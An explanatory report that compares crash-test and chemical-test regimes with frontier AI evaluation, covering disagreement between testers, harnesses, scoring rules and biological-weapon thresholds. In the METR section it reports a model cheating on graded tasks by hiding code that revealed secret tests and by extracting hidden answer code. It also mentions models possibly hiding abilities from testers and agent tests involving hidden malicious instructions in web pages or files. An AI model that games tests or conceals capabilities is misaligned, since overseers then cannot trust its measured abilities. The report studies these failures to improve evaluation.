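NHTSA now examines every new dummy before using it in a legal test. Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly describe the procedure in *The Process of Evalution and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*. Staff take several dummies apart and compare the pieces with the drawings. They then test the dummies in the laboratory, on sleds and finally in cars, so that they find most faults before the expensive stages. For one instrumented lower leg, they tested samples from several manufacturers three times each and averaged the readings.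 A leg's response then had to be within 10% of that average.

Two competing companies each designed half of a crash-test dummy of a ten-year-old child. They exchanged drawings, and each built the other's half as well. NHTSA bought a complete dummy from each company and assembled a third from the two original halves. Before it adopts a dummy, the agency also makes sure the drawings are free of patent claims and trade secrets, so that no company controls a device they all must use.

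### Star ratings

A 1972 US law required the government to tell car buyers how well different models protect people in a crash. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, began these tests in 1978 and published the first results in 1979. The legal standard required a crash test at 30 miles per hour, but the new programme tested at 35. Energy rises with the square of speed, so a crash at 35 involves about 36% more energy.

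Joan Claybrook, who led NHTSA when it chose the speed, explained the choice in a 2019 speech published by NRSPP, an Australian road-safety programme. She had assumed that carmakers tested their cars at four or five miles per hour above the legally required test speed, to allow for variations in manufacturing. In 1978 the president of General Motors told her that his company tested at 31. She couldn't raise the required speed so soon after the long fight over airbags. Instead, she decided to publish results from a harder test and let buyers put pressure on the companies.

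Carmakers didn't have to agree to this test. In 1978, Claybrook warned Japanese manufacturers that their small cars had done badly and that she would publish the results by make and model. By the time she published them, the manufacturers had prepared statements about the improvements they were making. US carmakers complained to the Transportation Secretary about *The Car Book*, a free booklet of results that 450,000 television viewers had requested. Claybrook's successor stopped publishing the booklet, but the tests continued. This is Claybrook's own account of her achievement, given 40 years later, but GAO's *Opportunities Exist to Enhance NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2005), a report from Congress's audit office, also found that the programme had encouraged manufacturers to make safer cars.

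NHTSA introduced stars for 1994 models after the Senate asked for clearer information. It used injury curves, which estimate the chance of a severe injury from the forces on a dummy. Researchers had derived them from experiments on biological specimens and from investigations of real crashes. For a frontal crash, NHTSA combined the chances of head and chest injury with the formula

P(either) = P(head) + P(chest) − P(head) × P(chest)

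If the forces indicate a 6% chance of a severe head injury and a 10% chance of a severe chest injury, the combined chance is 0.06 + 0.10 − 0.006 = 15.4%, which earns four stars. The table gives the bands that GAO reported in 2005.

| Stars | Chance of serious injury, frontal crash | Chance of serious injury, side crash |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 10% or less | 5% or less |
| Four | 11–20% | 6–10% |
| Three | 21–35% | 11–20% |
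| Two | 36–45% | 21–25% |
| One | 46% or more | 26% or more |

The border between two and three stars roughly matched the limits in the legal standards. The star bands were based on the chance of injury, so a car's rating didn't depend on how other cars performed, whereas most AILuminate grades depend on a reference model's performance.

The frontal star ratings used only the dummies' head and chest measurements, although the dummies also measured forces on the neck and legs. By 2004 most vehicles had four or five stars, so carmakers had little reason to improve further and buyers could see few differences between vehicles. By the time NHTSA finished publishing results for the 2004 models, customers had already bought over 46% of them.

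Europe combined ratings with law in the late 1990s. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) published its first ratings in 1997. Carmakers protested that no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo did so within months. The EU made front and side crash tests compulsory from October 1998. David Ward, who led Global NCAP, which promotes such ratings around the world, recalls in *Crashing Cars To Save Lives* that the industry strongly opposed the move. In a speech reported in RoadSafe's *Trust but Verify*, he said that 87% of new models had a Euro NCAP rating after 21 years, and that 79% of those had the full five stars. He credited the law and the ratings together with halving deaths among vehicle occupants and saving over 78,000 lives. Roads, seat-belt use and emergency medicine also changed over those years, so the tests' share of the improvement is uncertain.

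### The side that nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, has run its own crash tests since 1995. In its original frontal test, 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. Once nearly all cars did well in this test, IIHS looked at the frontal crashes that were still killing or seriously injuring drivers of cars with good ratings. About a quarter of them involved only the front corner, where the impact misses much of the structure that normally absorbs it. In 2012 IIHS introduced a "small overlap" test, in which 25% of the width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour.

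IIHS bases the rating on how far the structure is pushed into the cabin, the dummy's readings, and engineers' assessment of how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. The engineers' assessment might not have satisfied Judge Peck, but a private rating doesn't have to meet the legal test of objectivity. At first, about 10% of the vehicles tested were rated good and 40% were rated poor. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards.

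IIHS had tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. For the 2016 study, it crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor.

The Toyota RAV4 did worst. Its structure was pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and a door opened. In the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the outer parts, they could see that both vehicles were built differently on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also did much worse on the passenger side. IIHS thinks their makers had probably used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side, which an inspector couldn't see.

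The other three SUVs show that one-sided design did not cause every lower rating. The Buick Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, but it lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slipped between two airbags. The differences in the Hyundai Tucson and Honda CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests. None of the manufacturers had cheated. IIHS had encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that let them fix more vehicles quickly.

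IIHS also repeated its older 40% test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Many models are sold worldwide, and testers in countries where people drive on the left crash the opposite side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had less incentive to protect both sides. Testers in other countries had unintentionally closed a gap in the older test, which supports the argument that relying on a single shared test is risky.

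In 2017 IIHS began rating the passenger side. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that, of the other three cars, one was rated acceptable and two marginal. Because these were midsize cars, comparing their results with those for the small SUVs doesn't measure how much any model improved. But IIHS had said in 2016 that it might add the test, and many of the cars had new passenger airbags that seemed designed for it. IIHS also made a good or acceptable passenger-side rating a condition of its top award for 2018. Carmakers could submit their own test videos and data for some models, and IIHS ran occasional checks.

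Nearly every vehicle now gets a good rating on both sides. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares driver-side ratings with frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. After adjusting for vehicle type and weight and for who was driving, researchers found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles, almost the same as for good ones, and 5% for marginal vehicles. Crash databases don't identify small overlap crashes, so the study had to include every kind of frontal crash. The benefit is probably larger in the crashes that the test imitates.

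IIHS drops or changes a test once it stops distinguishing between cars. It ended the original 40% test in 2024, after adding a version with a dummy the size of a small woman in the back seat (IIHS, 2025). Its newer side test uses 82% more energy than the old one. The government has also followed some IIHS tests with legal requirements. Between 2013 and 2017, it phased in a roof-strength standard similar to IIHS's requirements.

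### Chemical safety tests

Chemical regulators had to learn to trust results from other countries. Laboratories test a chemical by exposing animals or cells to it and looking for harm. Governments began to demand such tests in the 1970s, after disasters such as the 1968 mass poisoning in Japan from contaminated rice oil. If each country required its own methods, a company would have to repeat the same study for each market, at great expense and using more animals. In the late 1970s, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, brought government experts together to write common methods, called Test Guidelines.

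A regulator also needed to know that a distant laboratory had followed the method. In the 1970s, US inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had fabricated safety data. The US government responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, and the OECD adopted its own version in 1981. The rules require a laboratory to put one person in charge of each study, write a plan before the study starts and keep the raw data. Staff who aren't involved in the study check the work, and government inspectors visit. These rules make it possible to reconstruct what a laboratory did, but they don't ensure that it chose a useful test.

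In 1981, OECD members agreed on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country follows an OECD Test Guideline and Good Laboratory Practice, the other members must accept its data, but they can draw different conclusions from it. For example, Germany and Japan could accept the same study of a pesticide's effect on fish, and one could allow the pesticide while the other restricted it. Governments could agree within a few years partly because each still decided for itself which results were acceptable.

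The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and companies about €309 million a year, mainly because laboratories don't have to repeat tests. The estimate depends on how many repeat tests countries would otherwise have required, which nobody can observe directly.

Before the OECD adopts a new test method, several laboratories usually try it on the same samples, in what is called a ring trial. One method adopted in 2010 tests whether a chemical irritates skin. Technicians apply the chemical to a layer of lab-grown human skin cells and measure how many survive. The chemical counts as an irritant if survival is 50% or less of the level in untreated tissue.

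Suppose, with invented figures, that three laboratories each test the same 20 chemicals under code numbers, so that nobody knows what to expect. For one chemical they measure viabilities of 31%, 34% and 36%, and all three call it an irritant. For another they get 44%, 52% and 58%, and they disagree. If they reach the same verdict on 17 of the 20, their agreement is 85%. The organisers would then look for why they disagreed on the other three. If one laboratory had rinsed the tissue for longer, for example, they could specify the rinsing time and run the trial again.

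The organisers need to include some chemicals close to the 50% line. If all twenty were either harmless or highly corrosive, the laboratories would agree almost perfectly and the organisers would learn little. They also need chemicals whose effects are already known, because three laboratories can all agree on a wrong answer.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Engineers knew how boilers fail. Toxicologists often understand less about how a chemical does its damage, but they can observe the damage in an animal or in cells. An industry can therefore agree on a test without a complete theory of the harm, as long as the test produces the harm or something close to it. Tests of a chatbot's answers meet this condition fairly well, because the harmful answer appears in the test. A hacking test measures only a skill, and the harm also depends on who uses the model, what other resources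 they have and how well their targets defend themselves. There is not yet an injury curve for converting a score on hacking exercises into a probability of serious damage.

Building such a curve would take many records of real harm. Suppose 1,000 drivers of poor-rated cars and 880 drivers of good-rated cars die over the same number of crashes. Chance would typically change the gap by about 43, the square root of 1,880, so a gap of 120 would be unlikely to arise by chance alone. If the deaths numbered 100 and 88 instead, the gap of 12 would be smaller than the typical chance variation of about 14, and researchers couldn't tell whether the rating made any difference.

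*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers may not be able to learn from accidents as older industries did, because some of the possible harms, such as an engineered pandemic, could be irreversible or global. This argument is strongest for biological weapons and loss of control. Ordinary cyberattacks are frequent, so investigators could in principle collect enough of them to check a hacking test, although they would need to know which model the attackers had used.

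AI products also change faster than those of older industries. NHTSA carries a car's rating over from year to year if the design hasn't changed significantly, and IIHS applied the Forester's 2014 rating to models up to 2018. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a model, to the software around it or to how people use it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer apply. A car rating also lapses when the manufacturer redesigns the car, but an AI auditor would need to be told about far more changes.

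Regulators have some leverage over AI. The EU can withdraw a model from its market, and the US government has already restricted one with export controls. Insurers have much less so far, and some want to exclude AI risks from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments decide quickly on insurers' requests for these exclusions and require frontier developers that sell to governments to have explicit cover for AI risks. An insurer that had to pay for the damage would have a reason to demand a good test, as boiler insurers did.

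Ratings alone would probably do less for AI than they did for cars. A five-star car protects its buyer and their family, but a company that buys an AI model gets little direct benefit from the model's refusal to help a stranger build a weapon, so it has less reason to pay extra for a good score. Car ratings had the same weakness for people outside the car. In 2005, the US programme still didn't test how badly a car injures pedestrians, although the European, Australian and Japanese programmes did. For harms to outsiders, the boiler code is a better precedent, because states made it law rather than leaving the choice to factory owners.

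Testers in the older industries could also assume that a product wouldn't react to being tested, apart from rare cases such as diesel cars programmed to detect an emissions test. Stelling and colleagues argue for preparing in advance instead of waiting for accidents, partly because an AI system might hide dangerous abilities. They add that competition could lead developers to put speed before safety. Carmakers competed too, but published ratings eventually let them advertise safety.

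The same study suggests which practices AI developers can borrow most easily. It scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score is 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 75% on governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can follow precedents from other industries, while risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that researchers are still developing. The scores measure companies' written commitments, not their actions, but the gap between governance and risk analysis is plausible. AI laboratories could adopt rules on study plans, raw data and independent checks with little change, but they could not use an injury curve in a hacking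 test.

AI testers could also adopt mutual acceptance of data before governments agree on a pass mark. CAISI, UK AISI and the EU's AI Office could accept results from each other's laboratories and still reach different decisions about release. Classified tests would have to stay outside the arrangement, because other governments couldn't examine their methods or raw data.

AI safety tests would first need to give similar results in different laboratories. A ring trial, in which several laboratories test the same fixed version of a model using the same written instructions, could check this without accident data. If their results differed widely, a regulator shouldn't yet base a release decision on the score. Similar results still wouldn't establish that the score predicts harm.

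## Why do competent testers get different results from the same model?

The nearest thing to a ring trial of an AI model took place in October and November 2024. The US, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, which Meta had published for anyone to download, and their technical staff met weekly to coordinate. One test was GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

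The staff compared their code and the model's answers, and found two causes. Their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how long the model could reason. Once they had fixed these differences, Singapore's score for the same model rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US result of 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for a second test, SQuAD2.0, which measures reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether a model makes something up. Britain gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US institute had the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving its instructions and got 82.7. Britain and the US stated errors of only 0.4 and 0.3 points, so either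 score alone would have looked precise, even though the two differed by more than nine points.

This was the first of several joint exercises by the network, which renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. These exercises and tests by METR, ARC Prize and OpenAI give measured examples of most of the ways testers come to disagree.

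### Model version, safeguards and access

Two testers may be testing different systems under the same name. Companies that host an open model sometimes compress it to save memory, or limit how much text it can take in. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It advises testers to run a few test items first, compare the scores with published ones and investigate any large gap.

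Safeguards can change a result even when the underlying model is the same, as an output filter did for Mistral Large in the AILuminate test. For a closed model, only the developer can provide a version without safeguards. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning.

Other outside testers have less access. Those who get none before release have to use the public product. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the product's guardrails can hide what the model is capable of, and that its usage limits may prevent testers from running enough attempts for a statistically meaningful result. Testers also get different amounts of time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than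 a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to adapt a test or repeat one that went wrong. A developer's own staff could therefore find an ability that an equally skilled outsider misses.

### The harness

The largest measured effect of a harness comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran the model in two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

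Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before it acted.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two best scores. Those scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both harnesses are run at maximum effort. A tester using the Standard harness would conclude that reasoning effort matters enormously, while one using the Provider Adapter would conclude that it hardly matters. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

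Both scores are correct. ARC Prize explains that the Standard harness compares companies' models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. If the test were about hacking, the Provider Adapter result would be more relevant to the danger, because an attacker would use whatever tools came with the model. A regulator who saw only the Standard result would underestimate that danger. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

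OpenAI had been making this point since the summer. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an effect at least as large.

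Readers can easily lose track of which harness produced a number. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's improvement over Sol on that harness is still large, but at least a third of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

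Testers can get the same results when they use the same harness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, checked its set-up for SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, by running GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own agent software. It reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

### Elicitation and budget

The network's third exercise, whose first results came out in July 2025, measured how much a tester's settings affect the results of a hacking test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly available models, labelled E and F in the report, on two sets of capture-the-flag exercises. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode has 79 easier ones. Everyone began with the same settings: ten attempts per task, a limit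 of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a command line, Python and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Each institute then changed one setting at a time.

Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but it had usually been repeating itself, and more tokens only prolonged this. Model F tended to give up early. When testers took away the Python tool, both models ran Python from the command line instead, although they used far more tokens.

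Two rewritten prompts that asked for more careful reasoning lowered the average InterCode scores. Model E's average fell from 67.5% to about 62%. The statistical analysis found no significant effect of prompts overall. But Llama had done best on SQuAD2.0 with the US institute's step-by-step instructions, so a prompt that helps one model on one test may not help with a different model or test.

Temperature mattered for one of the two models. As testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, that model tried more than twice as many different commands on InterCode, and its average score fell by about 39%. The other model hardly changed, probably because its default settings rule out unlikely words. The sensitive model is called E in the detailed analysis but F in the summary of findings.

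The number of attempts also mattered. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39. The result on about half the tasks could therefore depend on whether the tester allowed one attempt or ten. Repeating the test five times reduced the uncertainty in the average score, but going from five to ten reduced it only a little more.

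These results shouldn't reassure anyone testing a frontier model, because the two models in the exercise were too weak on Cybench for the token budget to matter much. Seah and colleagues caution that a low token limit could hide the abilities of more capable models, which may make better use of a larger budget.

### The scoring rule

METR estimates a model's "time horizon" from more than 100 programming tasks. It establishes how long each task takes a skilled person, from a few minutes to a day, and then works out what length of task the model completes half the time.

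GPT-5.6 Sol often found a way to pass METR's tasks without doing the work. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

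METR then had to decide how to score the attempts in which the model had cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs of the same model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, under METR's usual rule. If cheating counts as success, Sol could do jobs that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

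Each rule distorts the result differently. Sol might have solved some of these tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, so counting every such attempt as a failure may make the estimate too low. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for programming it didn't do. Leaving them out gave METR no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about the upper end. And if a model mainly cheats on tasks it finds hard, the remaining attempts are the ones it was more likely to pass.

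METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also thinks task wording and harness prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could agree to count cheating as failure and still get different scores.

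People and automated judges also score the same behaviour differently. In another part of the network's third exercise, two language models judged whether AI agents had acted safely, and people then labelled the same records. One judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask the user for clarification. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while the judges sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

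The human labellers disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. When a case was unclear, some labelled it pass or fail anyway and others chose "not applicable". The exercise calculated the pass rate by dividing the number of passes by all tasks, so a cautious labeller who often chose "not applicable" would make the agent look less safe.

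### Language

Tests in English can misrepresent how a model behaves in other languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a second joint exercise on this question, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. That exercise dealt with conversations. The third extended the work to agents, with participants from nine members of the network, including Kenya, Canada, France and South Korea.

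Singapore ran the same 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. In some tasks, the user asked directly for help with fraud. Others were harmless, but a web page or file that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. In a further group, the agent might leak private data just by handling it carelessly. The institutes tested two models as agents, with the same software and translated versions of the same tools. Each institute then labelled the results for one to three languages.

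The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller model in 14% to 35%. The larger model did best in English, but the smaller one behaved safely in 35% of tasks in French and 24% in English. Testers therefore couldn't have used an English score as an upper or lower limit for other languages.

A higher score didn't always mean a safer model. The smaller model resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team that labelled the Farsi results thinks the model was just worse at following them in Farsi. It also failed more often to use its tools in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

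The differences between languages are hard to interpret. The institutes ran each task once per language and model, and with 156 tasks each score has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. Translation sometimes broke the tools, for instance when a translator changed a name in a task but not in the program that had to look it up. Different people also labelled each language, so part of the apparent difference between Hindi and Japanese may come from differences between the labellers in Singapore and Japan.

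Two members of the network, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), followed up on the carelessness that the third exercise had revealed. They jointly tested whether agents expose sensitive data in routine work, when nobody is trying to trick them. An agent may not recognise that information is private, or may misjudge who is allowed to see it. They chose this subject partly because people and automated judges can disagree about such tasks. Whether a message leaks private data often depends on who receives it and what they already know.

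### Errors in the test

Sometimes the test is faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, which uses programming tasks from the history of real software projects. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, after examining the benchmark's 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30% of them were broken.

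OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the software project then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of all tasks. Neither group seems to have examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

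OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Some hidden tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject working programs. Some instructions leave out a requirement that the programmer could not have guessed, and others are misleading about what the program should do. In the fourth kind, the tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.

The fourth kind of error probably affected published scores. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model should have passed more than about 70%. But the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have passed a good number of the broken tasks. A low score may understate a model's ability, and a high score may include solutions that don't work.

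Testers who deal with the errors differently will publish different numbers. Suppose a model passes 560 of the 731 tasks, including 80 of the 200 that OpenAI's process found broken. A tester who keeps every task would accurately report 77%, and one who removes the 200 would accurately report 480 out of 531, or 90%.

OpenAI isn't a disinterested auditor, because other companies use this benchmark to compare their models with OpenAI's. But it had recommended the test a few months earlier and gained little by admitting that the recommendation was wrong. The network's hacking exercise had run into similar problems. The instructions for one InterCode task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this error directly caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. Across InterCode, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts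 and 40% of Model F's. Most of those tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have made both models look less capable than they were.

### When two rivals tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the safeguards wouldn't interfere with the tests, and published their findings in August.

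One of OpenAI's tests shows how much a ranking of rival models can depend on the scoring. The models had to answer factual questions without searching the web. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more but also got more wrong. Claude ranks higher if a wrong answer is penalised more than a refusal, but OpenAI's models may do better if both count equally as failures. Anthropic reported that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests.

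Neither company claimed to have made an exact comparison. OpenAI noted that each company knew its own models far better than the other's and had different access to the two sets. A developer has spent months learning which prompts and tools suit its own model, so it may get less out of a competitor's even when it is trying to be fair. Since the companies used different tests, the exercise also couldn't establish whether they would have got the same results from the same test. To find out, both would have to run one fixed test on all the models, including their own.

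### How much the choice of tester matters

Laboratories that measure physical quantities have a standard formula for this kind of disagreement:

reproducibility variance = within-tester variance + between-tester variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of results from their average. Within-tester variance is how much one tester's result would change if the same people repeated the test with the same method and a new sample of tasks. Between-tester variance comes from lasting differences in how testers work, such as their harnesses, prompts and scoring programs.

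Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's true success rate on a hacking test is 40%, that each tester uses 200 tasks and that the standard deviation between testers is 8 points. For a single tester, chance contributes

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points.

The total standard deviation is therefore

√(3.5² + 8²) ≈ 8.7 points.

If a score above 50% would trigger stronger safeguards, a tester's score has to be 10 points, or 1.15 standard deviations, too high to trigger them by mistake. If the results follow a normal curve, about one tester in eight would make that mistake. A developer free to choose its tester could easily find one who reported a lower score, and an equally dangerous model could get a different decision elsewhere.

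Adding tasks does little to help.

| Tasks | Standard deviation between testers | Total | Testers who report more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 points | 8.7 points | About 1 in 8 |
| 2,000 | 8 points | 8.1 points | About 1 in 9 |
| 200 | 4 points | 5.3 points | About 1 in 34 |

Increasing the number of tasks from 200 to 2,000 cuts the chance error from 3.5 points to 1.1 but doesn't reduce the disagreement between testers. Halving that disagreement reduces the total error much more, even with only 200 tasks. The usual margin of error leaves out this disagreement, because each tester calculates the margin from its own results alone.

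The SQuAD2.0 results allow a rough comparison with real testers. The scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 have a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, more than ten times the error that Britain or the US stated. Three testers are too few for a reliable estimate, and they had varied their prompts deliberately. But all three were government institutes that talked every week, and the test was simple and used no tools. The 36-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that testers could disagree much more when they test agents.

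### What would narrow the gap

Shared code and a joint review helped the institutes correct their programs, which cut the standard deviation of their three GSM8K scores from about 3.4 points to about 0.9. A fixed protocol could settle in advance how the program reads an answer, how long the model may reason, how many attempts count and what happens when the model cheats. Participants in that first exercise discussed pre-registration, in which testers write down their method before they see any results. This would also stop testers from deciding how to score cheating after seeing which rule gives the more convenient number.

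Some settings have to differ between models, but a protocol can standardise how testers choose them. Seah and colleagues recommend a quick trial on a few representative tasks to find the best settings for each model. They also recommend setting the token limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping, and checking that every task can be solved with the tools provided. This takes time that outside evaluators often don't have. The International Network leaves open which of its recommendations a tester with little money should prioritise.

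When testers can't agree on a method, reporting rules would still let readers see why their results differ. In its guidance, the Network asks testers to record even the company that served the model and the exact version of the test code. Testers should also keep complete records of the model's answers and the automated judge's decisions, since solving the GSM8K puzzle required such records. Charnock and colleagues add a three-level scale of access, from sending queries and reading the replies to examining and retraining the model. If testers reported their level, readers would know how thoroughly they had been able to study the model. Where experts disagree about a rule, a tester can publish the result under each one, as METR did with its three time horizons.

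Only a ring trial, in which each institute independently runs the whole test, would measure how much disagreement is left. The Network has come close, but its members have mostly divided the work, with each institute varying a different setting or labelling a different language. A ring trial would also require developers to keep the tested version of a model available after replacing it. The first trials should test agents, because the harness affects their results most and the Network's 2026 guide to automated testing mostly leaves agents out. Testers could then include the standard deviation between their results in the margin of error they publish.

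## What should count as a pass?

Even if every tester measured the same score for a model, someone would still have to decide whether that score was good enough. A boiler passes its test by holding pressure, which is what its buyer wants, whereas a pass in most frontier tests means only that testers did not find an unwanted ability in the model.

A developer whose model does have the ability can still argue that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI switched to this argument with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its safety framework. After more tests, it decided that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards for release, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The case for release then depended on how well those safeguards worked.

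### Three companies' thresholds for biological weapons

Help with biological weapons is among the most common threats in the policies of the 12 developers covered by METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so it is a good basis for comparing the policies. The table summarises the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gets from using the model. The labels CB-1 and CB-2 come from Anthropic's reports on its models.

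| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help to create known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without a person | For High, the tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: does the work of a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need for a new weapon | For CB-2, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
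| Google DeepMind | Tracked: uplift to people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | Critical: uplift to the same people adds expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

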